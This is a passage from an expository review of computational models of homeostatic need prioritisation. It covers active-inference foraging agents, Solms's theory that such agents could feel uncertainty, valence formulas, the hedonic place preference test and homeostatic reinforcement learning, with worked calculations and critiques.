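An agent with several needs may not be able to sense all of them well. In August 2026, two months before the study just described, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues tested what happens when such an agent concentrates on its most urgent need (*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*). Their agent had four bodily channels. Hunger and thirst could kill it. Suffocation could not kill it but made water less attractive, and the fourth channel carried a constant signal as a control. The values of $\kappa$ on the four channels could total at most 2.60.

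One version of the agent spread this budget evenly, with 0.65 on every channel. Another gave 0.90 to the channel it believed was neediest and about 0.567 to each of the others. A third used the same uneven split but gave the 0.90 to the *least* needy channel. Each version attempted 100 trials in each of 11 layouts, with 32 repetitions. Survival was the share of trials in which the agent lasted all 60 steps.

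The version that spread precision evenly survived 19.9% of its trials, and the version that directed precision according to need survived 41.4%. The third version did worse than the even one (95% confidence interval 10.8% to 18.1%), so uneven precision helps only when it goes to the right channel. Even a planner that knew the true rules of the environment survived only about 66% of the time.

The doubling depends somewhat on which layouts one counts. No version survived the layouts in which the farther resource was six cells away, probably because a full level lasts only five steps. On the medium-difficulty layouts, the even version scored zero. Grimbly and colleagues recommend using the absolute difference, which was 21.5 percentage points overall and 29 on the easy layouts. They left out a twelfth layout, but including it would have widened the relative gap, with survival at 0.174 and 0.378.

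The agent's more accurate estimate of its thirst seems to explain at most part of its better performance. The sharpened sensor model also enters the planner, and when Grimbly and colleagues withheld it from the planner alone, about half the benefit disappeared. In the reverse test, they gave the sharpened model only to the planner. On the easy layouts, this agent survived 86.5% of its trials, compared with 69.6% for the complete agent, although the sample was smaller and the intervals overlapped.

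A calculation shows how precision can affect planning without improving perception. The supplement to the August study explains that the reported runs switched off information gain, so plans competed on expected preference alone. Compare a plan that is sure to leave a need full with one that is sure to leave it empty. If the agent prefers the "full" reading to the "empty" one by an amount $\Delta$ in log probability, the two plans differ in score by

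$$\left(\kappa - \frac{1-\kappa}{5}\right)\Delta.$$

The factor in front of $\Delta$ is 0.88 when $\kappa$ is 0.90, and about 0.48 when $\kappa$ is 0.567. Sharpening the thirst channel therefore gives thirst about 1.8 times the weight of an equally strong preference on another channel. In this agent, what looks like attention to a need also makes the agent favour relieving it more strongly. This would also explain why the third version did so badly, since its planner gave most weight to the need that mattered least.

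On easy layouts, where hunger was usually the main problem, agents that always sharpened the hunger channel did as well as agents that followed the greatest need, and both survived 83% of trials. When the more urgent need alternated between food and water, following the greatest need did better by 23.5 percentage points. Its advantage over treating the channels evenly also shrank when food could turn to poison as the agent stepped on it. At the highest rate of poisoning, 8.4% of agents that followed the greatest need survived, compared with 4.3% of those that treated the channels evenly.

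The contrast was much larger with rigid sensor models, which had starting counts of 10, so that experience could barely change what the agent took its readings to mean. On three easy layouts, the even version survived none of its later trials, while the version aimed at need survived 90.5% of them. When only that version's perception received the sharpened model, survival fell to 2.3%, so nearly all the benefit in the rigid case has to come through planning.

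### Sharper sensing or stronger preference

Since precision can act like a preference, changing preferences directly might work just as well. The October study compared the two methods. *Precision routing* gives a precision of 0.90 to the need that the agent believes is closest to its lethal boundary and 0.525 to each of the other two. *Preference reweighting* leaves the sensors unchanged and makes food or water more desirable as the agent believes itself hungrier or thirstier.

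The reweighted preferences apply to food and water tiles, and only indirectly to bodily readings. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* explains why something like this can work. An animal that has learned that eating a burger raises its blood glucose can pursue the burger as a proxy, because it can't control its glucose as quickly. The grid has no such proxy for oxygen, because oxygen recovers by itself on land, so reweighting could protect oxygen only by favouring plans that kept the agent out of the water.

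The agents played 20 episodes of up to 120 steps in each of 11 layouts, with eight repetitions. Survival now meant the fraction of an episode the agent completed, so the scores are not comparable with those from August. The baseline agent completed 0.56 of an episode, or about 67 steps. Reweighted preferences raised this to 0.67, routed precision to 0.83 and the two together to 0.94. The gain from reweighted preferences alone was uncertain, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.27.

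Looking back over these results, Grimbly and colleagues noticed that preference reweighting had improved performance by 0.36 on the five layouts where the baseline agent struggled and reduced it by 0.11 on the other six. Perhaps reweighting commits an agent too strongly to one need, which would help when the agent is struggling and hurt when it is doing well. They tested this on 72 new layouts, using an analysis they had fixed before seeing the outcomes. The predicted benefit did not appear on the 24 hardest layouts, where the average effect of preferences was −0.008, with an interval from −0.025 to +0.016. If anything, the pattern was reversed, with a gain of 0.190 on the 24 easiest.

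The hard layouts may have been too hard for a useful test. Fifty-one of the 72 layouts tied at a baseline survival of 0.083, or ten of 120 steps, which is about how long an agent with ten levels of food and water would last without eating or drinking. If resources are beyond the three steps the agent can plan for, a stronger preference for them will not help it find them. Still, across all 72 layouts, each intervention improved average survival, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

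The two interventions differed more clearly in measurements inside the agents than in survival. On the original layouts, precision routing made the agent's beliefs about its needs more certain, while preference reweighting kept its most endangered need further from the lethal boundary. Reweighting also changed what the agent learned, even though preferences play no part in the learning rule. An agent that quickly relieves its needs spends less time in extreme states, so it has less opportunity to learn how to read its sensors there. The reweighted agent's model was worse averaged over all levels, but slightly better on the levels it had visited.

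Precision routing helped the simulated forager even when its sensors did not improve. In one variant, run on six of the original layouts, the body's readings kept their usual reliability, but the agent treated those from the channel with the greatest need as more reliable. It still survived an extra 0.33 of an episode compared with the baseline, so giving the right signal more influence seems to be enough for this agent.

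Unlike the two Cape Town methods, the one in *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (Khan and Lowe, 2024) moves a setpoint. Its agent needs energy and company. A simulated stress hormone, "cortisol", rises when the agent's observations become more surprising or when no action stands out as best, and changes in cortisol move the energy setpoint. Over ten runs of each version, the agent kept its energy above zero for 41% of the simulation with a fixed setpoint and no learning, 68% when it could learn how its states change, 89% when the setpoint could move, and 96% with both.

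Khan and Lowe attribute the improvement to a setpoint that adapts to an uncertain world, but simply starting with a higher setpoint might have given some of the same benefit. Their formula divides the setpoint by one plus the change in cortisol, so a rise in cortisol lowers the setpoint and a fall raises it. If cortisol rises by 0.2 and then falls by the same amount, the setpoint ends about 4% higher than it started, because $1.2 \times 0.8$ is less than 1. In the version without learning, the setpoint rose from 0.70 to 0.81, so the agent's hunger signal came on sooner.

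### What the designer supplies

The Cape Town agents learn much less than their behaviour might suggest. Grimbly and colleagues chose the needs, how fast they grow, which levels are lethal and what the agents prefer. They also gave the agents a correct model of how the body changes. Both agents learn what their bodily readings mean. The August agent also learns what its readings of the grid mean, whereas the October agent starts with a map of the food and water.

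The designers also wrote the rule that identifies the most urgent need. It computes how far each level is expected to be from full, as a fraction of that level's range, and selects the need with the largest shortfall. This calculation is separate from the minimisation of free energy. An agent could in principle infer where to direct its precision, and some other active inference models treat the control of precision as an action. In the foraging agents, however, the step that most resembles thirst taking over is this predefined comparison of three or four numbers. Grimbly and colleagues leave open whether an agent could learn the rule.

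Within those limits, the experiments show that an agent can set priorities among competing needs using only its uncertain beliefs about its body. Changing how much weight it gives one signal can be enough to help it survive longer. The August study describes this weighting as one sufficient way to set priorities, and the October results support that description, since preferences can also do part of the prioritizing. Because different mechanisms can produce similar survival, we could not tell from an animal's survival which of them it uses.

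"Death" in these simulations ends an episode. When a level reaches zero, the program records a failure and resets the body, but nothing in the agent breaks down. In August, the next trial began with every need satisfied and the agent kept the sensor model it had learned, so the even version could keep learning from its trials although it died in about 80 of every 100.

Mark Solms, a senior author of both studies, has a theory that implies an agent of this general kind could feel its uncertainty about its needs, but survival scores could not confirm this. The August version that increased precision on the channel with the least need had the same kinds of belief, the same planner and the same precision budget as the successful version. If those components were enough for feeling, the unsuccessful agent would presumably feel something too, even though it survived less often than the agent that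 never shifted its precision.

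## The claim that such an agent could feel its uncertainty about its needs

Solms, a neuropsychologist, makes a case for feeling that does not rest on survival. The philosopher David Chalmers asked why visual processing comes with experience when it could apparently go on "in the dark", and called this the hard problem of consciousness. Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, replies that vision is the wrong example. People perceive and learn unconsciously all the time, so an account of what vision does will never explain why some of it is conscious. But an unfelt feeling is close to a contradiction, so if we could explain what feelings do and how they do it, we might not need a separate explanation of why anyone feels them.

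On this view the basic form of consciousness is *affect*, meaning feelings with valence, such as hunger or fear, and perception becomes conscious only when it serves affect. Solms's main evidence is neurological. Children born without a cerebral cortex smile, laugh, fuss, arch their backs and prefer some toys and tunes to others. Small lesions in the upper brainstem cause coma, and patients report strong emotions when electrodes stimulate their brainstem and connected circuits. The children's apparent emotions are left unexplained if the brainstem merely switches the cortex on, as many neuroscientists think. This is fairly good evidence that feeling doesn't need a cortex, but much weaker evidence about which of the brainstem's functions constitutes feeling.

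Solms thinks the relevant function is a special kind of homeostasis. In his view, feeling becomes useful when automatic regulation fails, and he does not believe that thermostats, or even all living things, are conscious. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) give the example of animals trapped in a burning building. Breathing usually keeps blood gases in balance, but in smoke it no longer works, and an animal without feelings would survive only if it happened to do the right thing. An animal that feels air hunger can tell from moment to moment whether its actions are helping, and can change course before it is too late.

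Solms calls consciousness "felt uncertainty". On his account, a feeling is a need that has priority because the agent is uncertain how to meet it. He expects regulation that runs on fixed responses to be unconscious, which gives him an answer to the objection that anticipatory regulation continues in dreamless sleep. He also holds that a feeling and the accompanying brain activity are two appearances of one underlying function, as lightning and thunder are two appearances of an electrical discharge. If so, a machine that performed the function should have the feeling too. The 2026 paper applies this to a software agent with three needs. Conscium, a company that works on machine consciousness, partly funded the research.

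### Precision as pleasure and displeasure

Solms and Friston (2018), in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, had already claimed to specify "sufficient conditions for attributing feeling to being". In Solms's 2019 account of their mathematics, affect is the adjustment of precision. Write $e$ for a prediction error and $\omega$ for its precision. Free energy, and the rate at which precision changes to reduce it, are

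$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\omega e^2 - \ln \omega\right), \qquad \frac{d\omega}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\omega} - e^2\right).$$

Suppose the precision is 1. An error of 2 makes it fall at a rate of 1.5, so uncertainty grows, which Solms identifies with displeasure. An error of 0.5 makes the precision rise at a rate of 0.375, which would be pleasure on his account.

The same precision also multiplies the error that drives action, so the push to act is $\omega e$. Precision settles at $1/e^2$, which makes the push $1/e$. A lasting error of 2 would produce a push of 0.5 and a lasting error of 4 a push of only 0.25, so an agent that followed this rule alone would neglect a need more as it got worse. The Cape Town foragers did the opposite and gave the neediest channel the most precision. Solms does say that the body's basic expectations take priority because experience cannot override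 them. This might prevent the neglect, but the equation does not include it.

For a master's thesis at Delft, *Affective Active Inference and Precision Estimation*, Timmer (2024) built a working version, a simulated microscopic animal called Hydar that needs food and a suitable temperature. Hydar adjusts its precisions by the free-energy rule. It could set priorities among its needs both when its preferences conflicted and when Timmer added noise to one external sensor after another. Timmer counts this as support for Solms's account of affect. The result supports the claim that precision can prioritise needs, but Timmer took the link between a prioritised need and a conscious one from Solms, and the simulation did not test it.

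### Three features and a boundary

Solms and colleagues argue that affect has three features which together make it conscious. Its valence is subjective, in that a shortage of oxygen is bad for an animal in a burning building but not for the universe. Affect also comes in distinct qualities, because an animal has to track its needs as separate categories. Staying cool doesn't help it if it is suffocating. Finally, affect is selectively salient. A lecturer may not notice their bladder filling for an hour, until the lecture ends and they can do something about it, unless the need becomes acute enough to interrupt them.

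According to Solms and colleagues, a feeling simply is a state with these features. They illustrate this with Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows everything about how the brain processes colour but has never seen any. Many philosophers think that Mary would learn something new when she first saw red. If she had studied affect instead, Solms and colleagues say, she could tell from the functional description alone that "there must be something it is like" to be the system. They add that swapping one person's red for another's green would not change behaviour, whereas swapping pleasure for pain would soon be fatal. But they concede that this only limits what a conscious affect could feel like, and does not show that affects must be conscious.

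The agent's point of view is supposed to come from a *Markov blanket*, the sensory and active states that carry all influence between a system and its surroundings. In the Cape Town software, the blanket consists of the readings the agent receives from the simulated body and environment and the actions it sends back. The body is outside the blanket, like the environment, so the agent can be wrong about its own thirst.

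Solms and colleagues think this gap between the agent's inferences and its actual condition makes the inferences subjective. They say that an agent with perfect access to its own state could not have subjectivity. It also could not have a feeling of free will, they say, because it would simply observe its own processes running. The program is deterministic, but the agent is uncertain what to do, and they suggest that it could therefore experience itself as choosing.

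### Valence during one foraging episode

Other researchers have proposed definitions of valence that could be computed for such an agent. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define it as the negative rate of change of free energy, so things feel good while free energy falls and bad while it rises. According to a survey of such theories in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026), Hesp and colleagues (2021) instead identify valence with changes in an agent's confidence in its model of how to act.

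The two proposals give different results for a simple forager that prefers a water level of 10, senses its level accurately and loses one unit per step. It knows that there is water either to the east or to the west, but not which. At step 2 it sees the water, and at step 4 it starts to drink. Free energy here is half the squared distance between the agent's water level and 10, and the probability it assigns to its best plan is a rough measure of its confidence.

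| Step | Event | Water level | Free energy | Change in free energy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Searching | 6 | 8 | | 0.50 |
| 1 | Searching | 5 | 12.5 | +4.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Sees water | 4 | 18 | +5.5 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Approaches | 3 | 24.5 | +6.5 | 0.95 |
| 4 | Drinks | 6 | 8 | −16.5 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Drinks | 9 | 0.5 | −7.5 | 0.95 |

If valence follows free energy, the forager feels worse and worse until its first drink, even with the water in view. Joffily and Coricelli also use the acceleration of free energy to distinguish emotions. They would call the accelerating rise fear, the reversal at step 4 relief, and the slowing fall afterwards happiness. If valence follows confidence, the forager feels good at step 2, when it sees the water, and drinking adds almost nothing because events are going as it expected.

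A thirsty walker would probably enjoy both the sight of the water and the first mouthful, so each proposal seems to capture about half of the episode. Joffily and Coricelli can recover the other half, because they compute free energy separately at each level of a hierarchical model. Free energy could be falling at the level that represents the agent's prospects while it rises at the level that represents its thirst. They explain pleasant surprises the same way. When an old friend turns up at the door, the surprise is unpleasant at the level that predicts physical events, but pleasant at a more abstract level where one expects to be near people one loves. This explanation is a bit strained, since few people notice the unpleasant part. Relying on levels also means that the theory makes no definite prediction about an episode until the levels are specified, and Joffily and Coricelli accept that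 it has to be tested relative to a particular generative model.

Steady discomfort is harder to explain. Suppose the forager finds a trickle that exactly replaces what it loses, so it stays at a level of 3. Its free energy remains at 24.5, so the rate of change is zero and its valence is neutral. Solms similarly holds that feelings change in quality only when the size of the errors changes, and notes that something is always changing in a real body. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why a dull headache can stay unpleasant all afternoon.

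Valence in this sense can guide an agent without being felt. Joffily and Coricelli use it to control how fast a simulated agent learns. Rising free energy suggests that the world has changed, so the agent gives recent evidence more weight. It adapted much like a more complicated agent that explicitly estimated how changeable its world was. *The Problem of Meaning* applies the same quantity to a simulated agent that moves by "running" and "tumbling", as bacteria do, and treats falling free energy as feedback that the agent is doing well and should carry on. Joffily and Coricelli add that an agent need not represent its own valence. We can therefore use a formula for valence to work out when a state would feel good or bad if the agent had feelings. To argue that it does have them, Solms and colleagues need their three features and the blanket.

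### The hedonic place preference test

In 2024, researchers on animal and artificial consciousness met in Kathmandu. The organisers had invited 27 people, including Solms, and asked those present to vote informally for the single test that gives the most compelling evidence that a non-human agent is conscious. The *hedonic place preference* test won. Solms and colleagues stress that this does not make it the best test, but it suits an agent that cannot talk. They wanted agreement on a method in advance so that critics could not change the criteria afterwards.

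An animal that repeatedly finds food in one place will spend more time there. This is ordinary conditioned place preference, and it can be explained without consciousness because the animal evolved to seek food. In the hedonic version, the experimenter gives a drug such as cocaine or morphine instead. Zebrafish come to prefer the place where they received the drug, although it meets none of their nutritional needs and they did not evolve to seek it. The natural explanation is that they like or want the feeling. Zebrafish also have separate brain circuits for feeding out of hunger and feeding for taste, and in humans feeding for taste is associated with reported pleasure.

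Solms and colleagues think it would be easy to get their agent to do something similar. They would give it the sensory signals that used to come before relief of a need, but withhold the relief. The agent would infer that it had a chance to reduce that need, prioritise it and move towards the place. It would keep going back until the neglected need grew too large for the misleading signals to mask. They predict this behaviour, but the paper reports no experiment in which the agent showed it.

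How long the agent kept returning would depend on how it learns. Say it has found water at nine of ten blue tiles, and someone then replaces the water with a useless liquid. If it counts its successes, its expectation of finding water starts at 90% and takes eight useless visits to fall to 50%. Starting with larger counts would make the preference last much longer, and it would be odd if that made the agent more likely to be conscious.

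The artificial version also seems to lose what made the test persuasive in fish. A preference for cocaine is interesting because the fish's need for food doesn't explain it. The agent, however, goes to the place because it wrongly infers that the place will meet a need. It is more like a fish taking a lure than a fish seeking cocaine, and taking a lure is a mistake about food, which isn't by itself evidence of pleasure. Solms and colleagues could reply that drugs deceive the brain in the same way, and that the two cases differ only in where the deception enters. But if so, the fish's behaviour is weaker evidence than the voters in Kathmandu thought.

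Solms and colleagues expect critics to say they have merely hijacked a reward signal. They reply that this also describes human addiction, and that it is unreasonable to demand behaviour without a mechanism. They also describe two "zombies", agents that feel nothing, to show that the test cannot determine whether an agent feels anything. One has no uncertainty about its body, so it notices at once that the "cocaine" is not nutritious and stops going to it. The other has a faulty sensor that registers the cocaine as food. It passes the test without any uncertainty or experience, and soon runs out of fuel.

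They conclude that feeling depends on the agent's mechanism and does not require a place preference. Even an agent that someone gently pushes away from its preferred state, and that must infer its condition under uncertainty, "may likewise be said to involve feeling". This is a reasonable conclusion about the test. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* also makes feeling depend on causal structure: a change in a signal's weight counts as felt when the system computes it from its own variables, but not when someone sets it from outside. A forager whose precision an experimenter adjusted by hand could behave exactly like one that adjusted its own, but by this criterion only the second would feel anything. But if behaviour cannot settle the question, the claim that the Cape Town agent could feel depends entirely on the argument from its architecture.

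### Is a hidden body enough for a point of view?

A car's navigation system infers the car's position from noisy satellite signals. It has no direct access to that position, its estimate can be wrong, and one can draw a Markov blanket around the system. Hardly anyone thinks the system feels anything when it loses the signal in a tunnel. It has a point of view only in the thin sense that it receives limited information.

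Solms himself conceded much the same in 2019, writing that nothing about the dynamics of a Markov blanket distinguishes conscious from unconscious processes, and that "subjectivity" and "consciousness" are not synonyms. He thought feeling arises from a particular kind of complexity, in which the system has several needs, their relative importance changes, and uncertainty becomes the main determinant of what it does. So Solms and colleagues can say that the navigation system lacks needs of its own, while their agent moves towards its own "oblivion" when it infers wrongly. This is a fair reply, though Seth would probably not accept it for a simulated body. But it means the blanket contributes only the possibility of error, and the rest of the explanation has to come from the needs.

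It is also unclear which blanket matters. One could draw a boundary between the agent and the simulated body, or around the planner alone, which receives beliefs from the rest of the agent and returns an action. The planner has no direct access to the body either. Solms's 2019 paper suggests a way to choose, since it describes the nervous system as regulating the whole body's needs on the body's behalf. The relevant system would then be whatever regulates those needs. This seems sensible, but it again uses regulation to pick out the point of view.

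*Consciousness in active inference* sets a stricter condition for subjectivity, which is that a system must evaluate how well its own model fits the world. It must do so over several timescales at once, from the correction of a single movement to expectations about how much control it has in general. The minimal agent of the 2026 paper would probably not qualify. Solms and colleagues say in a footnote that their agent does not observe its uncertainty, and that it adjusts its plans in response to new readings, not because it represents its uncertainty. In 2019, by contrast, Solms described precision as "the *representation of uncertainty*". A person can be 60% sure of something without noticing any doubt, so an agent can be uncertain without feeling uncertain. Solms and colleagues would say that the feeling is the state of uncertainty itself, which helps to choose actions, and that it needs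 no inner observer. That avoids a regress of observers, but it leaves them without an obvious way to distinguish felt uncertainty from uncertainty that is not felt.

### From the three features to feeling

Uncertainty is also probably not what makes a feeling bad. Someone with a toothache may be quite certain of the pain and of what would stop it. Solms can reply that he means uncertainty in the technical sense, since he equates expected free energy with uncertainty about an action's consequences. Take the earlier agent whose preferences give "full" a probability of 0.9, and suppose its sensor is perfect. A plan that is certain to leave it full has an expected free energy of $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11. A plan that is certain to leave it empty has one of $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.30. The agent is equally certain of both outcomes, so the difference comes entirely from its preferences. The technical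 sense therefore covers the toothache case, but it makes "felt uncertainty" a misleading name for what is mostly expected failure. It also weakens the argument that perfect access would abolish feeling, because an agent with a perfect sensor could still expect to fail.

Whether the three features imply experience depends on what they mean. Solms and colleagues say they use their terms in a deflationary sense. "Subjective" means good or bad for the system, "qualitative" means belonging to separate categories, and "salient" means selected for action. They illustrate a qualitative difference with weight and height. But a spreadsheet can keep weight and height in separate columns, and neither column feels like anything. Similarly, a lack of water is bad for a tree whether or not the tree feels it. Combining the features in a single controller gives a much better description of what feelings do,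 but concluding that "there must be something it is like" still requires the functionalist premise that a state which does all this is a feeling.

The argument is serious for anyone who accepts that premise. Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Valence Computation as Higher-order Inference via Conceptual Self-Processing*, do not think that prediction errors alone can explain the evaluative quality of emotion. They propose that valence comes from value judgements that draw on a concept of oneself. The Cape Town agent has no such concept, but zebrafish presumably don't either, so this requirement may be too demanding.

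Solms's general reply is that one can ask why vision does not go on in the dark, without experience, but that it is "perverse" to ask this about affective arousal. He is right that a feeling nobody feels is hardly a feeling. But the word "feeling" already implies experience, and he still has to show that the word applies to the agent's prioritised need. Solms and colleagues also note that Thomas Nagel, whose definition of consciousness they use, agrees that an affective zombie is logically impossible. This supports their claim only if the agent has affect in Nagel's sense, which they have yet to show. Their confidence also varies. They hope to offer no more than "a clue" to how a physical theory might explain feeling, but in the conclusion they write that a deceived agent "will indeed have the subjective feelings" that go with its optimistic belief.

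Solms has a more careful answer to the objection that a zombie could do everything his theory describes. He grants that evolution might have found a way to prioritise needs without consciousness, but says this gives us no reason to doubt that vertebrates do it by feeling, just as we walk on legs even though walking doesn't necessarily require them. This is a good answer for vertebrates, because we know from our own case that there are feelings to explain. But his concession weakens the case for the agent, because if needs can be prioritised without feeling, the agent might be prioritising its needs that way.

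## How homeostatic reinforcement learning turns need into reward

Homeostatic reinforcement learning also sets priorities among competing needs, but does so by making relief rewarding. This idea goes back at least to 1943, when the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals repeat whatever reduces a drive, the push to act that comes from a bodily need. In his theory, a food pellet rewards a hungry rat because it makes the rat less hungry. Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it could not explain some findings.

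Animals often eat and drink before they need to, and a cue that predicts cold makes them shiver while they are still warm, which pushes their temperature above normal. A light that comes on before food can also become rewarding, as money does for people, although neither light nor money reduces a drive. Perhaps the most awkward finding for Hull came in 1952, when Miller and Kessen reported that rats quickly learned to run down an alley for milk they could drink, but showed no motivation to run for milk that went straight into the stomach. The milk should have relieved their hunger either way. Conversely, animals seek out saccharin even though it contains no calories.

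In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), Keramati and Gutkin kept Hull's central idea and tried to fix the rest of his theory. They gave drive an exact formula, passed the resulting reward to a reinforcement learning algorithm, and used taste as a proxy for food's effect on the body. Their 2014 paper, *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, adds simulations of several animal experiments.

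### From deficits to reward

Let $h_i$ be the current value of one internal variable, such as blood glucose, and $h_i^*$ its setpoint. Drive is the $m$-th root of the summed $n$-th powers of the deviations:

$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}.$$

An outcome $K$, such as a mouthful of food, moves the body from $H$ to $H + K$. Its reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K).$$

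With $m = n = 2$, drive is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the setpoint. The 2014 paper gives $m = n = 1$ as the Euclidean case, but that is the plain sum of the deviations. Keramati and Gutkin want $n > m > 1$ so that the model matches animal behaviour. The 2011 paper has $m > n > 2$, which does not fit the formula. Keramati and Gutkin also propose that drive, defined this way, is equivalent to surprise.

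If $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, and an animal is 3 units short of food with no other needs, its drive is $\sqrt{3^4} = 9$.

| Units of food eaten | Distance from setpoint afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 below | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 below | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 above | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 above | 9 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 above | 16 | −7 |

Cutting the deficit from 3 to 2 gives a reward of 5, while cutting it from 1 to 0 gives only 1, so the same mouthful is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. This fits experiments in which each pellet requires more lever presses than the last, where hungrier rats keep pressing for longer. Past the setpoint, extra food lowers the meal's total reward and eventually makes the meal a punishment. Older models multiplied the size of a meal by the level of deprivation, which implies that a bigger meal is always better. Keramati and Gutkin list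 this difference among their testable predictions.

The formula also makes the animal avoid risk. A guaranteed unit of food gives a reward of 5, but a coin toss between nothing and two units gives an average reward of only 4.

A second need reduces the reward from food. If the animal is also 3 units short of water, its drive starts at $\sqrt{81 + 81} \approx 12.7$, and the first unit of food lowers it to $\sqrt{16 + 81} \approx 9.8$, so the reward is about 2.9 instead of 5. The root causes this reduction, because with $m = 1$ the thirst term would cancel out in the subtraction. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence of similar interference in animals, such as a calcium shortage reducing the appetite for phosphorus.

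If the animal is 3 units short of food but only 2 short of water, a unit of food gives a reward of about 4.2 and a unit of water about 0.8. The more urgent need takes priority without the separate rule that the Cape Town foragers required. But this result depends largely on the exponents, which the theorist chooses. In the published reviews of the 2014 paper, a reviewer who identified themselves as the free energy principle's originator objected that such arbitrary parameters weaken the claim to explain what an animal ought to do. Keramati and Gutkin replied that the main patterns hold for a wide range of values.

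The learning algorithm addresses Hull's difficulty in explaining why lights and money can be rewarding when they don't themselves reduce a drive. If a light always comes one step before food worth 5, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the agent's estimate of the light's value rises to 4.5, so the agent will work to turn on the light.

Learned values can become outdated when needs change. A habitual learner stores how much reward an action has brought, but not which outcome produced it, so it cannot tell which values to revise when it becomes hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the learner multiplies all its values by the ratio of its new drive to its old one. A rat that trained at a drive of 4 and now has a drive of 8 would double the value of every habit, including looking for water. This scaling is exact only if all the rat's needs have grown in the same proportion.

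### Why later rewards must count for less

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the setpoint, provided that it discounts the future. Write $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$, and suppose that the agent reaches its setpoint at step $w$. Then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{w-1} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\left(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{w-2} D_{w-1}\right).$$

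The left side is the discounted reward, and the last bracket is the discounted sum of deviations. The agent cannot change its starting drive, $D_0$, and $1 - \gamma$ is positive as long as $\gamma$ is below 1, so maximizing the discounted reward also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations.

At $\gamma = 1$ the bracket drops out, and the total is $D_0$ whatever path the agent takes to zero drive. If the agent ends at a nonzero drive, the total is the starting drive minus the final drive. Suppose one agent goes straight from a drive of 4 to 0 and stays there, while another goes from 4 up to 8, back to 4 and then to 0. Without discounting both earn 4, because the second agent recovers the reward it lost when its drive rose. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the first still earns 4, but the second earns only $-4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 2.84$.

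Keramati and Gutkin took this as a reason why animals discount future rewards. One reviewer found the argument bizarre, because an animal that heats up to 45°C would die before it could collect the reward for cooling down. The reviewer thought it more plausible that animals discount because the future is uncertain. Keramati and Gutkin then withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation. The need for discounting also comes from their choice to reward *changes* in drive. If an agent instead received a penalty equal to its drive after each step, the penalties would total 0 on the direct route and 12 on the detour, so it would prefer the direct route even at $\gamma = 1$.

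The objection about 45°C also raises the problem of how an animal could learn to avoid a deadly state without visiting it. Keramati and Gutkin added a simulation in which untrained agents start 30 units from the setpoint and move one unit at a time. At first they move at random, so long runs in one direction are rare, and each step away from the setpoint is punished, which makes that step less likely next time. One agent never went beyond 40 units in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents that each ran for 1,500 trials, the furthest any strayed was 61 units. These agents could not die, though, and at least one would have crossed a lethal limit set at 50.

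Yoshida and colleagues point out in their 2025 review that bodily variables affect one another, so correcting one may require disturbing another for a while. A fever, for example, moves body temperature away from its normal value but helps the body fight an infection, which may reduce the total deviation over time. An agent that maximises discounted reward can learn to accept such temporary disturbances, because the proof concerns the whole sum rather than each step.

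The proof depends on how Keramati and Gutkin define reward. A reviewer pointed out that the result holds only within their theory, and that it leaves out rewards such as sex, which have no obvious setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin then added the words "within this framework" to the abstract.

### Warming up before the cold

Discounting can also explain why an animal shivers before it is cold. Suppose a cue tells the animal that its temperature is about to drop by 2 degrees, and that it can first warm itself by $k$ degrees. With the exponents used above, the drive from a single variable is the square of its deviation. The animal earns most by minimising

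$$k^2 + \gamma(2 - k)^2.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this comes to 3.6 if the animal does nothing, 1.9 if it warms up by one degree, and 4 if it warms up by two. The best choice is just under one degree, which leaves it slightly too warm and then slightly too cold. At $\gamma = 1$, every choice of $k$ gives the same total reward, so the animal has no reason to prepare. The best choice also depends on the exponents. If drive were the plain distance from the setpoint, the animal would minimise $k + 0.9(2 - k)$ and do best not to shiver in advance.

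The 2014 paper tests this idea on a 1980 experiment in which Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a distinctive cue before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers their temperature. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose well above normal. The cue had evidently come to trigger a warming response. After several days without ethanol the response weakened, and the drop was larger again when the injections resumed.

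In the simulation, an agent that sees the cue either starts a "tolerance" response, which slowly raises its temperature, or does nothing. Ethanol follows an hour later. The reward for each choice is the discounted reduction in drive over the next 24 hours. Keramati and Gutkin ran 500 agents, which chose the tolerance response increasingly often and overshot the setpoint when the ethanol did not come. The researchers fitted the parameters to the first eight days and kept them for the days that followed, so the later days are a real test of the model. The test is modest because the agent had a suitable warming response from the start and needed to learn only when to use it.

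One reviewer thought Keramati and Gutkin had reinvented *incentive salience*, a theory on which cues come to motivate behavior. They replied that the computational version of that theory multiplies a cue's learned value by a factor for the animal's current bodily state. The rat's temperature is still normal when the cue appears, so that factor would not motivate the rat to warm up.

### Tasting water and absorbing it

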